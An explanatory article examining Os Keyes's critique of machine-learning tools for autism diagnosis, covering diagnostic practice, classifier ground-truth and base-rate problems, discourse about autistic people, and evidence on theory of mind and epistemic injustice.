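# Os Keyes's critique of AI for autism diagnosis

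## Autism diagnosis, its automation and Keyes's writings

AI for autism diagnosis is the use of machine learning, meaning software fitted to examples, to screen people for autism or diagnose it. The tools range from phone questionnaires to cameras that track toddlers' eyes. Os Keyes, a researcher on technology and gender who writes as an autistic person, has criticised the field since 2019. Criticism of medical AI usually concerns whether the software gets the answer right and whether it fails some groups more than others. Keyes accepts that such errors matter but sees the main harm in how researchers describe autistic people and in the authority that a diagnosis carries. Much of the argument concerns how clinicians reach a diagnosis and how engineers copy them.

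### How clinicians diagnose autism

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour. A psychologist, psychiatrist or paediatrician watches the person, talks with them and, if the person is a child, asks the parents about early development. Clinicians can also use two standard instruments. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), an examiner sets up play, tasks or conversation and scores what the person does. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) is a long interview with a parent or carer. Both produce scores with cut-offs, but the clinician still has to consider the scores alongside the other evidence and compare all of it with written diagnostic criteria.

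In the United States those criteria come from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders. A person must have lasting difficulties in back-and-forth social exchange, in nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and in making and keeping relationships. They must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sound, touch or other sensations. The signs must have begun early in life, must impair daily functioning, and must not be better explained by intellectual disability.

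There is no accepted blood test, brain scan or genetic test for checking an autism diagnosis. In *Condition Critical*, an essay for the magazine Real Life, Keyes contrasts autism with lung cancer, where a tumour either is or isn't malignant. An autism diagnosis is usually judged against the DSM definition, which has changed between editions. If two competent clinicians disagree about a child, they can keep observing, but no further measurement will settle the disagreement.

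### Why researchers want to automate it

The plainest reason is the queue. NHS England (2026) counted 310,794 people with an open referral for suspected autism in May 2026. The count for June was lower, 294,792, but one large provider had sent no data that month; without that provider in either month, the queue grew by about 6,900. In March, by NHS England's count, the total was 270,701, and 89.7% of those referrals had stood open for at least 13 weeks. (March brought only 12,750 new referrals, so a rise of 40,000 by May probably owes something to changes in which providers report.)

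The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, recommends a wait of no more than 13 weeks between referral and first appointment. A health minister confirmed in a written answer that no standard covers the wait for the diagnosis itself (Parallel Parliament, *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder and Autism*, 2025). The official waiting times also stop at the first contact that NHS England records a person as attending, so they understate how long people wait for a diagnostic decision. Even by this measure, the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times November 2025* (2025) put the average wait in England at over 16 months, with one trust's figures missing, and the charity's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) gave averages of up to three years in some areas.

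Access is slow, and England's health ombudsman, Paula Sussex, also found that it is inconsistent and that care is fragmented, according to SocialCareToday's *National guidance needed to improve ADHD and autism care* (2026). The Lowdown's *Stronger controls on private providers of autism and ADHD services needed* (2026) describes an independent review for the government in October 2026 that reported "strong concerns about consistency and quality" in private providers' assessments.

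American researchers made much the same case years earlier. Hsu (2018) wrote in *Can a computer diagnose autism?* that clinicians can diagnose autism accurately at age two, but that the average age of diagnosis in the United States was four, and families sometimes had to visit the nearest autism clinic for several appointments. Some of the researchers had autistic children themselves. Martin Styner, who studies autism at the University of North Carolina, wondered whether he had been fooling himself by not seeing the signs in his son, who wasn't diagnosed until he was six. Gregory Abowd, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, took up the subject after the older of his two autistic sons was diagnosed.

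Cost and disagreement between clinicians are also arguments for automation. In *Automating autism*, Keyes (2020) quotes researchers who called existing diagnosis "expensive, subjective and time-consuming". A program costs little to run again and always gives the same output for the same recording, whereas two clinicians may disagree. It may also detect signs that people miss. Hsu describes work in which Geraldine Dawson's team at Duke University showed videos to 104 toddlers, 22 of them autistic, on a tablet whose camera recorded their faces. The software measured a two-second delay in the autistic children's response to their names, which Dawson thinks a clinician could easily overlook.

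These are serious reasons, and the English figures leave little doubt about the shortage. They give less support to another premise of the field, that earlier diagnosis is better. Hsu states this as fact, but Bennett and Keyes (2019) dispute it in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, arguing that an early label can also expose a child to harmful therapies that aim to change their behaviour, and to other people's assumptions about cost, incapability and risk. The people in the English queue already have a referral. A screening program for toddlers would find children nobody had yet referred, which would lengthen the queue unless clinics could see more people.

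### How a diagnostic system works

In the research Keyes surveyed, some teams filmed eye movements, gait, head movements or upper-body posture. Others analysed voices, put a screening questionnaire on a phone, or tracked people's attempts to name the emotions in a video. Many of the methods also used a robot to run or record the test, on the theory that a robot would be unbiased.

A recording is too bulky to classify directly, so engineers usually reduce it to features, which are numbers that summarise it. For a video, these might be the share of time a child spends looking at a face, or the delay before the child turns at the sound of their name. The answers to a questionnaire can be used as features directly. With deep learning, the branch of machine learning that most excited the researchers Hsu interviewed, engineers do not have to choose the features by hand, because the training process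 derives them from the raw data. This process can find combinations that no clinician would think to look for. It can also leave researchers unable to say what the software has picked up. Charles Nelson, who co-led a study that predicted infants' later ADOS scores from the electrical activity of their brains, told Hsu that he had this difficulty with his own results.

Next, the researchers train a classifier on data from children whom clinicians have already diagnosed as autistic and from a comparison group. They record each child as a list of features, *x*, and a label, *y*, which is 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for none. The classifier is a formula *f* that turns *x* into a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the numbers in *f* until the scores are as close as possible to the labels. The engineers then pick a threshold, and the program flags any child who scores above it.

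Researchers test the classifier on children whose data was not used in training and compare its output with clinicians' diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of diagnosed children it flags, and specificity is the share of undiagnosed children it does not flag. Engineers call the diagnostic labels the "ground truth", a phrase that suggests more certainty than clinical judgements provide.

Much of Keyes's critique starts from the use of clinicians' diagnoses as the standard for judging a classifier. A classifier that always agrees with the clinicians gets a perfect score, so this kind of test cannot show that it is better than they are. It may be faster or cheaper, but it repeats their mistakes. Bennett and Keyes point to established biases in who gets a diagnosis, by gender, race, class and geography. If clinicians wrongly judge a girl not to be autistic, she is recorded in the data as a 0,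 and a classifier that misses her too is scored as correct. Her family then gets the same wrong answer from a doctor and from an apparently objective machine. Studies that follow infants until they are old enough for a diagnosis are more ambitious, because the software has to make its prediction before any clinician has seen symptoms, but a clinician's judgement still determines whether the prediction counts as right.

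Researchers in the field have raised further technical doubts. Catherine Lord, who developed the ADOS, pointed out to Hsu that boys receive about four times as many autism diagnoses as girls, so a program that seems to detect autism may only be detecting boys. A program can also fit the quirks of a small dataset so closely that it fails on new people, a problem called overfitting.

Because autism is rare, a classifier that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the children it flags in the general population. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In a test with 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic children, it flags 90 autistic children and 10 others, so 90% of its flags are right. Hsu's figure for the United States in 2018 was about one autistic child in 60. At that rate, 100 of every 6,000 children are autistic. The same classifier flags 90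 of them, along with 590 of the 5,900 who are not autistic, so only 13% of its flags are right. Such a tool might help decide which children a clinician should look at more closely, but it could not replace the clinician.

### The medical model and neurodiversity

All of this assumes that the diagnostic criteria describe what autism is. The medical model of disability shares that assumption. Under this model, autism is a disorder in the individual, marked by missing or stunted social skills and emotional awareness, and it should be found early and treated. Supporters of neurodiversity see autism as a human difference that is not in itself a defect to correct. For example, the DSM-5 counts repetitive movement as a symptom, while Keyes cites research that presents it as a way of coping. Keyes also describes positions between these two, including the work of sociologists and historians who study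 how "autism" became a category.

People can hold the neurodiversity view without opposing diagnosis. Support services often require one, and the National Autistic Society welcomes the rise in diagnoses because clinicians are now recognizing people they used to miss, particularly women and girls. Bennett and Keyes see the value of diagnosis and object when biased tools shut children out of support, but they also object that better tools would strengthen the idea that a formal diagnosis is the only legitimate way to be autistic. It is hard to satisfy both objections with software, because a more accurate classifier would help more children get diagnosed but leave psychiatrists in charge of diagnosis.

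Keyes also discusses the origins of the diagnostic criteria. In *Condition Critical*, Keyes draws on the sociologist Gil Eyal and colleagues to recount how American psychiatry separated autism from "childhood schizophrenia", a label that doctors gave disproportionately to Black children. The essay presents racism as the motive, saying that white middle-class parents did not want their children associated with a "Black disease". *Automating autism* more carefully treats the parents' wish as one part of the story. This weaker claim is enough to support Keyes's point about ground truth, which requires only that something besides research helped to draw the boundary that classifiers now learn to reproduce.

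### Keyes and the writings

Keyes did their doctoral work in human-centred design and engineering at the University of Washington, a university that, as they note, itself develops algorithms for diagnosing autism. Before turning to autism they wrote about software that infers gender from photographs, in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018). They later became a postdoctoral fellow in political science at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, according to Tech Policy Press, with a book, *Trans Science*, under contract. Five texts bear on the critique:

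- August 2019: *What is the Point of Fairness?*, a workshop paper with Cynthia Bennett on what a fairness test leaves out, with autism diagnosis as one of two cases.
- December 2019: *The Body Instrumental*, an essay in Logic magazine on automated gender recognition.
- May 2020: *Automating autism*, the main text, in the Journal of Sociotechnical Critique.
- March 2021: *Truth from the machine*, by Keyes, Hitzig and Blell, on AI research that tries to find and fix identities, with case studies on autism and homosexuality.
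- After September 2021: *Condition Critical*, on what happens to a diagnosis once algorithms deliver it.

*The Body Instrumental* uses the history of trans medicine to make an argument about measurement that is relevant to autism diagnosis, though the paper does not discuss autism. In 1966 the endocrinologist Harry Benjamin published a scale that sorted trans patients into six types, and doctors used the type to decide who should get hormones or surgery. The scale assumed that a normal life was a heterosexual one with two fixed genders. Patients who didn't fit went without treatment, and some lied to fit. Benjamin's picture of a "true" transsexual became part of later diagnostic rules and public ideas of what a trans person is. Keyes concludes that a measuring tool changes the thing it measures once institutions rely on it to decide who gets what.

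*Condition Critical* applies the argument to autism. Suppose that health services build diagnosis around software that analyses video, and new research then finds that speech or sound is vital to understanding autism. Adding sound to the criteria would make scientific sense, but the installed systems couldn't use it, so both the research and the revision would become harder to justify. Unlike the effects of Benjamin's scale, which took place over decades, this is a forecast, and Keyes gives no example of software that has yet held back a change in the criteria.

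*Automating autism* focuses more on how AI developers describe autistic people than on the tools they build. Keyes analyses research papers and one company's publicity, and argues that people who build AI around autism portray autistic people as unable to communicate, know themselves or act for themselves. The usual remedies for harm by AI depend on injured people being able to complain and be believed, so Keyes argues that this portrayal takes away autistic people's means of disputing both the technology and what its makers write about them.

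## What research papers and company materials say about autistic people

*Automating autism* rests on two sets of texts. The larger is 82 research papers on diagnosing autism with machine learning. Keyes searched for papers that contained "machine learning" and either "autism" or "autistic", then added any paper that cited one of these and dealt with diagnosis or screening. Keyes concedes that these search terms were narrow and that adding "neural network", for example, would have turned up different starting points, but argues that following the citations partly makes up for this. It probably does, but papers that cite one another also tend to use the same phrases, so some of the uniformity Keyes found may come from this way of gathering them.

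The second set concerns Daivergent, a company that employed autistic people to label training data for AI. Two data scientists, Dai and Mahida, founded it in 2017. Dai has an autistic brother and Mahida an autistic cousin, and they worried about what would happen to their relatives once services for children stopped. Workers earned $15 to $20 an hour, and the company also trained them in workplace norms. Keyes collected the company's website, its marketing and all the press coverage found through the news database LexisNexis, from December 2017 to December 2019.

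The two cases have little in common. University researchers use AI to label people as autistic, while Daivergent paid autistic people to label data for AI. Keyes chose them because they differ, reasoning that a picture of autistic people found in both is probably common elsewhere in AI. But anyone who writes about autism, in AI or outside it, is likely to start from diagnostic criteria that define it by social difficulties. This weakens the inference, since the two cases could agree whether or not AI has anything to do with the picture. Keyes partly accepts this, calling the portrayal "conventional" and claiming only that AI work reinforces it "in a small way".

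The method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for the assumptions they repeat and the people those assumptions constrain. Keyes had no fixed list of categories. They noted how each text described autism and where it placed autistic people in relation to the work, grouped the notes into themes, and drew openly on their own background knowledge to interpret them. The paper names five themes and then sets them aside:

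- Autism is a bodily fault that needs correcting.
- Autism is an epidemic, and therefore urgent.
- The projects are attempts to make autistic people more normal.
- The reason to act is financial productivity.
- The texts rarely discuss race or gender, and the implied autistic person is white and male.

Keyes lists these mostly to be open about the method and gives little evidence for them. Keyes pursues one further theme, whether the texts portray autistic people as able to know things and communicate what they know.

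### Communication, self-knowledge and choice

Keyes quotes diagnostic papers that refer to autistic people's "serious shortcomings in their social skills", "serious problems with being creative" and "delay or perversion in language", including one that claims "about 50% of people with autism can never ... make useful speech". Daivergent's publicity was kinder in tone, but alongside the jobs it advertised social skills training and interest groups where workers could meet like-minded people. Keyes takes this to imply that autistic people have no community until a company supplies one, when in fact they have many, some run by people who don't speak. This criticism of the interest groups seems harsh, since many employers offer them.

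These quotations vary in how much they prove. Difficulty in social exchange is a diagnostic criterion, so a paper on diagnosis can hardly avoid mentioning it. The figure for speech is a factual claim that readers could check. No criterion requires the word "perversion". Some of the phrases read like second-language English, and "perversion" may be a poor translation of something closer to "distortion". If so, we would judge the writers differently, but the word would still give readers the same impression.

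Keyes relies much more on inference for the claim that autistic people don't know themselves. According to an influential but disputed account associated with the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, autistic people lack theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. Many philosophers think that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. If both ideas are right, someone who can't understand others may also understand themselves poorly. Keyes finds this conclusion in philosophy, where Jeanette Kennett credits only "the highest-functioning autistic people" with "some capacity for introspection". None of the diagnostic papers that Keyes quotes states it, and the main evidence that AI researchers share the view is that they so rarely ask autistic people anything.

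The quotations about autistic people's ability to choose and act are more direct. One paper warns that an autistic person "can become very dangerous for himself, his family and the society", and another claims that autism affects self-control. Daivergent praised autistic workers for their "perseverance" and "sense of loyalty", and for being able to do repetitive labelling "month after month". Keyes thinks this sounds like a description of machines, and doubts that a company with this view would take an attempt to unionise seriously.

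Keyes concludes that these texts present an autistic person as a machine rather than a person. Keyes admits that the portrayals of inhumanity are "largely indirect", and the most vivid example concerns neither diagnosis nor Daivergent's own staff. In an article that also covered other employers, a manager at the software company Salesforce praised workers with intellectual disabilities who stock pantries and brew coffee. He called them "these folks" and said they let "people" who come in "focus on work". Keyes points to the contrast between "folks" and "people", and between what the workers do and "work". But a manager could say the same of any catering crew, so the example gives little support to such a strong conclusion.

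### Who gets to speak

Keyes's claims about whom the researchers and the company consulted are stronger, because a reader can check them. In a study by Tariq and colleagues, parents decided who took part, and the researchers called the parents the "participants", although the data covered autistic people up to the age of 17. Irani and colleagues adapted their system to feedback from parents. Thabtah designed a screening app for "parents, caregivers and more importantly health professionals". Keyes notes that this leaves out people who suspect they are autistic themselves.

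Daivergent's founders spoke for its workers. Mahida said that he and Dai had autistic family members and so "know the type of things they enjoy doing". He said of autistic people in general, "They want to work in tech." Although the company's pitch was that autistic people are good at the job, no autistic person speaks in its materials or press coverage, with one exception that Keyes mentions but never describes.

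Some of this is innocent, since a two-year-old can't comment on an app and researchers normally need a parent's permission to study a child. But a 16-year-old can answer questions, and autistic adults could have told a design team what it is like to be assessed.

It is unknown how common these descriptions are. Keyes coded the texts alone and doesn't report how many of the 82 papers use each description. Keyes quotes or describes about ten of the papers when setting out the main theme. These examples show that different teams published similar descriptions, but they don't show whether the typical paper is as bad as the ones quoted or merely restates the DSM in its first paragraph.

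Keyes's critique also lacks a comparison group. Papers on detecting diabetes from eye scans don't usually quote people with diabetes, and nobody takes this to mean that the researchers think those people don't understand their own lives. Keyes could fairly answer that leaving out autistic people's views does more harm because, unlike people with diabetes, they face a stereotype of lacking self-knowledge. But that wouldn't show that autism researchers are worse than others at consulting the people they study.

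### Reviews that count

Several teams have counted some of what Keyes describes, though mostly in the related field of technology for autistic people to use. Keyes co-wrote one of these reviews, *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research* (Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues, 2019), before *Automating autism* appeared. It examined 185 papers, from 148 projects, on technology for autistic children under ten. Only 21 projects involved anyone besides the researchers in the design, and only 10 involved the children themselves. The review also sorted the technologies by purpose, and behaviour analysis, the category that includes diagnosis, was the only one with no participatory projects. This count is the closest to Keyes's subject, but still not very close, since the review classed just one paper in that category as diagnostic.

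A larger share of the evidence concerns robots. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, analysed 142 papers from 2016 to 2022 on robots for autistic people and found that 93.5% applied the medical model. The figure sounds like strong support for Keyes, but the coding rules produced most of it. Rizvi and two co-authors counted every paper that proposed a robot for diagnosis, treatment or therapy as a medical-model paper, whatever words it used. By that rule all 82 of Keyes's papers would qualify before anyone had read past the titles. (The arithmetic is also off. Rizvi gives the 93.5% as 129 papers, which fits a total of 138, not 142.)

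Rizvi found far lower numbers when searching for particular words. Deficit-based language appeared in 11 papers, and 27 used terms such as "abnormal" or "typically developing", which treat non-autistic people as the norm. The true figures may well be higher, because a word search misses terms that aren't on its list. Even so, the harsh phrases in *Automating autism* may be much less common than projects that treat autism as something to fix.

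The robot papers support Keyes's critique better on participation. Nearly 90% had no input from autistic people at the design stage, and 17.7% took no account of autistic people's perspectives at any stage, consulting only therapists, carers or special educators. Rizvi found no adult participants in 86% of the studies. UC San Diego's news article *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* restated the first finding as nearly 90% of researchers "didn't bother to ask" autistic people whether they needed the technology. That goes too far, since a paper may not mention every conversation behind it.

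Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues (2024), in *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, judged that three of a dozen reviews of autism robots used inclusive language and ten used "harmful deficit language". These counts add up to one more than the number of reviews, and the team doesn't explain how it separated the two categories. They also cite a more useful survey, in which autistic people in Scotland ranked 25 topics for research. Treatments and interventions, the purpose of most of the robots, came 24th. Identifying and diagnosing autistic people, with support afterwards, came second. The case against robot therapists therefore doesn't apply directly to diagnostic software, because autistic people may object to how researchers write about them and still want the research.

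Judging whole sentences is harder than counting words. For *AUTALIC* (2024), Rizvi and colleagues took 2,400 sentences from the forum site Reddit and asked nine trained annotators which ones were ableist, meaning prejudiced against autistic people as disabled people. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, agreed poorly with the annotators. A smaller model that the team trained on the data still flagged many harmless sentences. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), which uses the same dataset, two autistic adults independently labelled 100 randomly chosen sentences. They disagreed on 52 of them, about as many as if they had chosen their labels at random.

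The result raises doubts about any study, including Keyes's, in which one person decides what a text implies about autistic people, although two annotators are very few and forum posts are messier than journal prose. For its main labels, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* gives extra weight to annotators who are autistic or hold accepting attitudes. This may be the right policy, but it is also a decision about whose reading counts as correct, much like treating clinicians' diagnoses as ground truth.

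None of these studies counts descriptions of autistic people in the diagnostic papers themselves. Other papers extend Keyes's argument without measuring anything. Roderick (2024), in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, cites Keyes in arguing that behavioural therapies try to bring autistic people as close to "normal" as possible. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, argue that AI projects often treat disability as a medical deficit and non-disabled people as the authorities on it. Their examples are deafness, blindness and stuttering, so if they are right, the pattern is not limited to autism.

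### The dispute over deficit language

Autism researchers also argue among themselves about wording. In *Avoiding Ableist Language* (2021), Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues objected to terms that present autistic people as inferior and suggested alternatives for researchers. For example, a researcher can write "non-autistic" instead of "typically developing" and describe the support someone needs instead of calling them low-functioning. Both Rizvi and Hundt and colleagues recommend the paper to people who build robots.

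Hundt and colleagues illustrate the objection by summarising a parody diagnosis of non-autistic people, "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder", whose symptoms include trouble with direct communication and a "restricted, repetitive need for small talk". Many non-autistic people would recognise themselves in some of the items, but the list is still insulting because it presents every difference as a deficit.

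Alison Singer and colleagues replied in 2023 that researchers need clinical terms to describe severe impairment. Some autistic people injure themselves, need care around the clock or never speak. Singer and her colleagues argued that if researchers may write only about differences, it becomes harder to describe the people with the greatest needs and to make the case for services or treatments for them. Later that year Bottema-Beutel and another group of colleagues defended the original position in *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research*, subtitled "a false dichotomy".

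Bottema-Beutel's side seems to have the stronger argument about how to describe one person. "She does not speak and hits her head against walls" is blunt and accurate without using a word like "deficit". "Delay or perversion in language" is ruder and vaguer. But people writing a clinical trial or a budget request need a short name for a whole group, and Singer's side has a point there, because careful descriptions of individuals don't provide one.

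New vocabulary alone would not satisfy Keyes. They use "discourse" to cover who can know things and by what methods, and a team could replace every objectionable word and still take feedback only from parents. Singer's argument raises a different difficulty, because a parent may be the best witness when a child has no reliable way to communicate, and *Automating autism* gives no rule for such cases. Keyes does not deny severe need, though. Spiel and colleagues, including Keyes, criticise advocates who call autism a "gift" instead of a disability, arguing that this ignores the real needs of some autistic people.

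### A retracted paper that cites Keyes

Researchers can cite Keyes's critique without absorbing its argument. On 19 November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published *Bridging the Gap*, in which Shimei Jiang presented an AI system meant to diagnose autism and explain its results to clinicians and carers. A blog post, *Don’t trust anything from the Anhui Vocational College of Press and Publishing*, reproduces the passage on Keyes. Jiang credits "Keyes et al." (Keyes was the only author) with emphasising "the dangers of dehumanizing narratives", and says Keyes wanted AI to be transparent and interpretable, partly "to build trust among clinicians and caregivers".

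Jiang's summary is close to the reverse of what Keyes argued. Right after a sentence about dehumanising autistic people, it leaves them out of the list of those whose trust matters. Keyes complains that researchers listen to clinicians and families instead of autistic people, and lists transparency among the principles that fail when developers don't regard the people affected as credible.

Readers also ridiculed the paper for its first figure, which was evidently made by an image generator and included a bicycle, the word "AUTISM" next to a small orb, and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". *Medical Frymbial*, a post on an Emory University blog, observed that the journal took nine days to add an editor's note. The fullest account is *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, an article in the newsletter No Breakthroughs. The newsletter contacted Nick Erickson about the machine-learning model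 that Jiang used. Erickson, who had only glanced at the paper, thought the model was a reasonable choice for a dataset of 120 samples, but said that Jiang had got its name wrong and had wrongly called it suitable for large datasets.

Rafal Marszalek, the journal's editor-in-chief, told No Breakthroughs that two independent reviewers had supported publication after two rounds of review, and that the journal was now retracting the paper over its methodology and one of its figures. His reasons did not include the paper's garbled account of Keyes, which the reviewers could have caught only if they knew the original. On 8 December Research Square, which hosted the preprint of *Bridging the Gap*, withdrew it and said the paper had been retracted that month, but its link to the notice has another journal's identifier. Because the paper is so bad, it is a poor guide to the rest of the field.

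## The argument that autistic people lose the standing to be believed

Insulting descriptions would matter less if autistic people could simply answer them. Keyes argues that often they can't, because the same descriptions give everyone else a reason not to believe the answer. In *Automating autism* Keyes develops this argument over several pages, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Researchers, companies and the wider public describe autistic people as unable to communicate properly.
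2. They explain this by a missing theory of mind.
3. If people understand others by simulating them, autistic people must lack self-knowledge too.
4. A person without self-knowledge is not a credible witness, even about their own life.
5. Other people treat someone without credibility as lacking agency and, in the end, as less than a person.

Keyes reconstructs other people's reasoning without endorsing it. Evidence that autistic people do have a theory of mind would help Keyes's case, since it would show that the disbelief rests on a mistake. The case would be weaker if people didn't reason this way, or if doing so didn't lead to the harm.

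### Being recognised as a knower

The steps about credibility and personhood draw on feminist epistemology, which asks who counts as a knower as well as what counts as knowledge. A patient may know that a drug makes her ill, but that knowledge doesn't affect her treatment until a doctor believes her. Keyes also cites the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd for the idea that a society built around rationality ties being human to being seen as able to know. Keyes writes more bluntly that "someone who is not a recognisable knower is not a person".

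The best-known account of this kind of harm is Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Reynolds and Timpe explain in *Disability and Social Epistemology* that it concerns harm to people "specifically in their capacity as a knower". Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of a prejudice about the kind of person speaking. A doctor who doubts a patient because a blood test contradicts what the patient says may be mistaken, but isn't committing testimonial injustice. Keyes can apply the idea to autism only if the doubt comes from a bad generalisation, and the obvious candidate is the belief that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

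### The evidence on theory of mind

In the classic test, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it, and a child who answers "in the box" fails, apparently because they can't separate what Sally believes from what is true. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported in the 1980s that autistic children tended to fail such tests. For years Baron-Cohen described the deficit as unique to autism and universal among autistic people.

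In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reject both descriptions. Deaf children, blind children and children with Down syndrome are also more likely to fail theory-of-mind tests, and many autistic people pass them. The tests also depend heavily on language. In one study, vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation in scores.

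Several of the founding results also shrank or vanished when repeated. In one early study, children arranged pictures into a story about what a character intended, and autistic children scored 1.7 standard deviations lower than the others. When four other teams repeated it, the pooled gap was 0.04. For a test called Strange Stories, in which people explain why a character lied or joked, the gap fell from 1.7 to 0.23 over more than a dozen repeats. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count this as a failed replication because their unusually strict 99.9% confidence interval just includes zero. The conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.38, which would indicate a small real gap.

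Other researchers put the difference much higher. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, which compares published meta-analyses across autism research, reports average gaps of 0.8 to 1.1 for theory of mind, the largest of any area it covers. But even a gap of 1 would leave about one in six autistic people above the non-autistic average, if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width. A diagnosis alone would be a poor guide to whether a particular person understands other minds. It also isn't clear that the tests measure one ability, because scores on Strange Stories hardly correlate with scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.09 on average, across 27 samples).

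Keyes's claim that people believe the theory has better support. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that over three quarters of the 500 top-ranked articles on the subject assert, without new data, that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and that psychologists have argued it in court. Keyes took the title *Automating autism* from Yergeau's book *Authoring Autism* and relies on the book for much of the argument. Yergeau is therefore not a neutral source, but anyone can check the replication figures.

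### Misunderstanding in both directions

Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, offered a different explanation for the same difficulties, which he called the double empathy problem. When two people experience the world very differently, each struggles to understand the other, so the difficulty is mutual. The breakdown is more jarring for the non-autistic person, who rarely experiences one and can restore a sense of normality by deciding the other person is defective. Milton suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, because they have to live in it. His paper is a short theoretical essay with no data.

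Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by having 72 adults play a version of the game Telephone. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain, who told it to the second, and so on. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster, as Milton would have predicted.

*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 311 participants in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas who passed an invented story and a factual passage along chains of six. Autistic and non-autistic chains again showed no significant overall difference, but this time the mixed chains did just as well. There was also an unpredicted hint that autistic chains lost details of the invented story slightly faster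 than non-autistic ones (p = 0.042).

This result is a setback for Milton's theory, but it arguably supports Keyes's argument better than the earlier finding it failed to replicate. The people who decide whether to believe an autistic patient are mostly not autistic, and in this experiment information passed between the two groups as well as it did within either. However, everyone in the study spoke, and average IQs were high, so the findings can't be extended to people who don't speak or who have an intellectual disability. Retelling a story is also much easier than explaining your distress to a doctor.

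Psychologists still disagree about how much the double empathy problem explains. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, call it poorly conceptualised and say that researchers confuse it with other ideas. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the deficit theory is no clearer, citing a review that found 31 definitions of empathy in autism research. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it adds no evidence for Milton's theory. They also suggest that autistic people may misunderstand each other because they have learned to hide their own ways of communicating. That may be true, but a theory is hard to test if it can explain both why autistic people understand each other and why they don't.

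### From self-knowledge to credibility

Even if some autistic people struggle to read others, and even if we understand other people by simulating them, it doesn't follow that those autistic people don't know themselves. To simulate someone, you have to know your own mind, allow for how theirs differs, and put the two together, and you can fail at any of these. An autistic woman who finds fluorescent light painful and wrongly assumes that her colleague does too is mistaken only about her colleague. Keyes doesn't raise this objection, though it would help them show that the disbelief is unfounded.

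Some psychologists doubt autistic people's self-knowledge. Gernsbacher and Yergeau say the standard claim includes the idea that autistic people fail to understand "that they themselves have a mind". One version of the false-belief test asks children about their own earlier beliefs. The experimenter shows a child a sweet packet, opens it to reveal erasers, and asks what the child had thought was inside. So Keyes has good grounds for attributing this doubt to psychology, even though the diagnostic papers they quote don't state it.

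Poor self-knowledge, however, would justify doubting only some of what a person says. Someone may misjudge their own motives and still report accurately that an assessment lasted ten minutes or that a treatment hurt. Keyes's argument depends on people extending their doubt from claims about motives to reports like these, and the best evidence that they do comes from people who have been disbelieved.

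Keyes co-wrote one such account, *I am just terrified of my future* (Ymous, Spiel and colleagues, 2020), in which disabled researchers who study technology for disabled people describe their experiences in a series of vignettes. They report that others have "denigrated, dismissed or treated as invalid" their views, particularly when these clash with the usual approach to accessible technology. They call this epistemic violence, meaning harm done to people by shutting them out of producing knowledge.

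Testimony like this can show that such dismissals happen, what they are like, and that academic credentials don't prevent them, but not how common they are. It is also weak evidence about motive, because academics routinely dismiss each other's views, and the person dismissed often can't tell prejudice from ordinary disagreement. Readers can take these limits into account without thinking the authors less reliable because they are disabled, which would be the prejudice the paper describes.

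Reynolds and Timpe discuss a harder case, from the philosopher David DeVidi. Some autistic people give an "automatic no" to any break in routine, such as going for a walk or stopping at the bank, and settle on their real answer only after more discussion. DeVidi says that good practice is not to accept the first answer, and that only someone who knows the person well can tell when the decision is final. This seems right for a walk, but a carer who has learned that "no" often doesn't mean no could also override a refusal of treatment.

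### From credibility to personhood

The final step, from not being believed to not being a person, is the weakest. We doubt what small children and people with advanced dementia tell us, but we still think it wrong to hurt them. Likewise, a researcher can describe a severe impairment without denying anyone's personhood. Keyes doesn't really answer this objection, but the objection is weaker if we read the claim as being about how institutions behave. Hospital staff may sincerely regard a patient as a person and still ignore him when he refuses something.

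Keyes's evidence from AI is thin and mostly indirect here, as the Salesforce quotation shows. Writers outside AI have been more explicit. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who wrote that autistic people see others as "hunks of flesh moving mindlessly through space". This does not quite call autistic people inhuman, but anyone who believed it would have little reason to ask them what a clinic had done to them. Williams (2021) points out in *I, Misfit* that robots built as therapy for autistic children have the monotonous voices and jerky movements that diagnostic measures treat as signs of autism.

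### The harms Keyes describes

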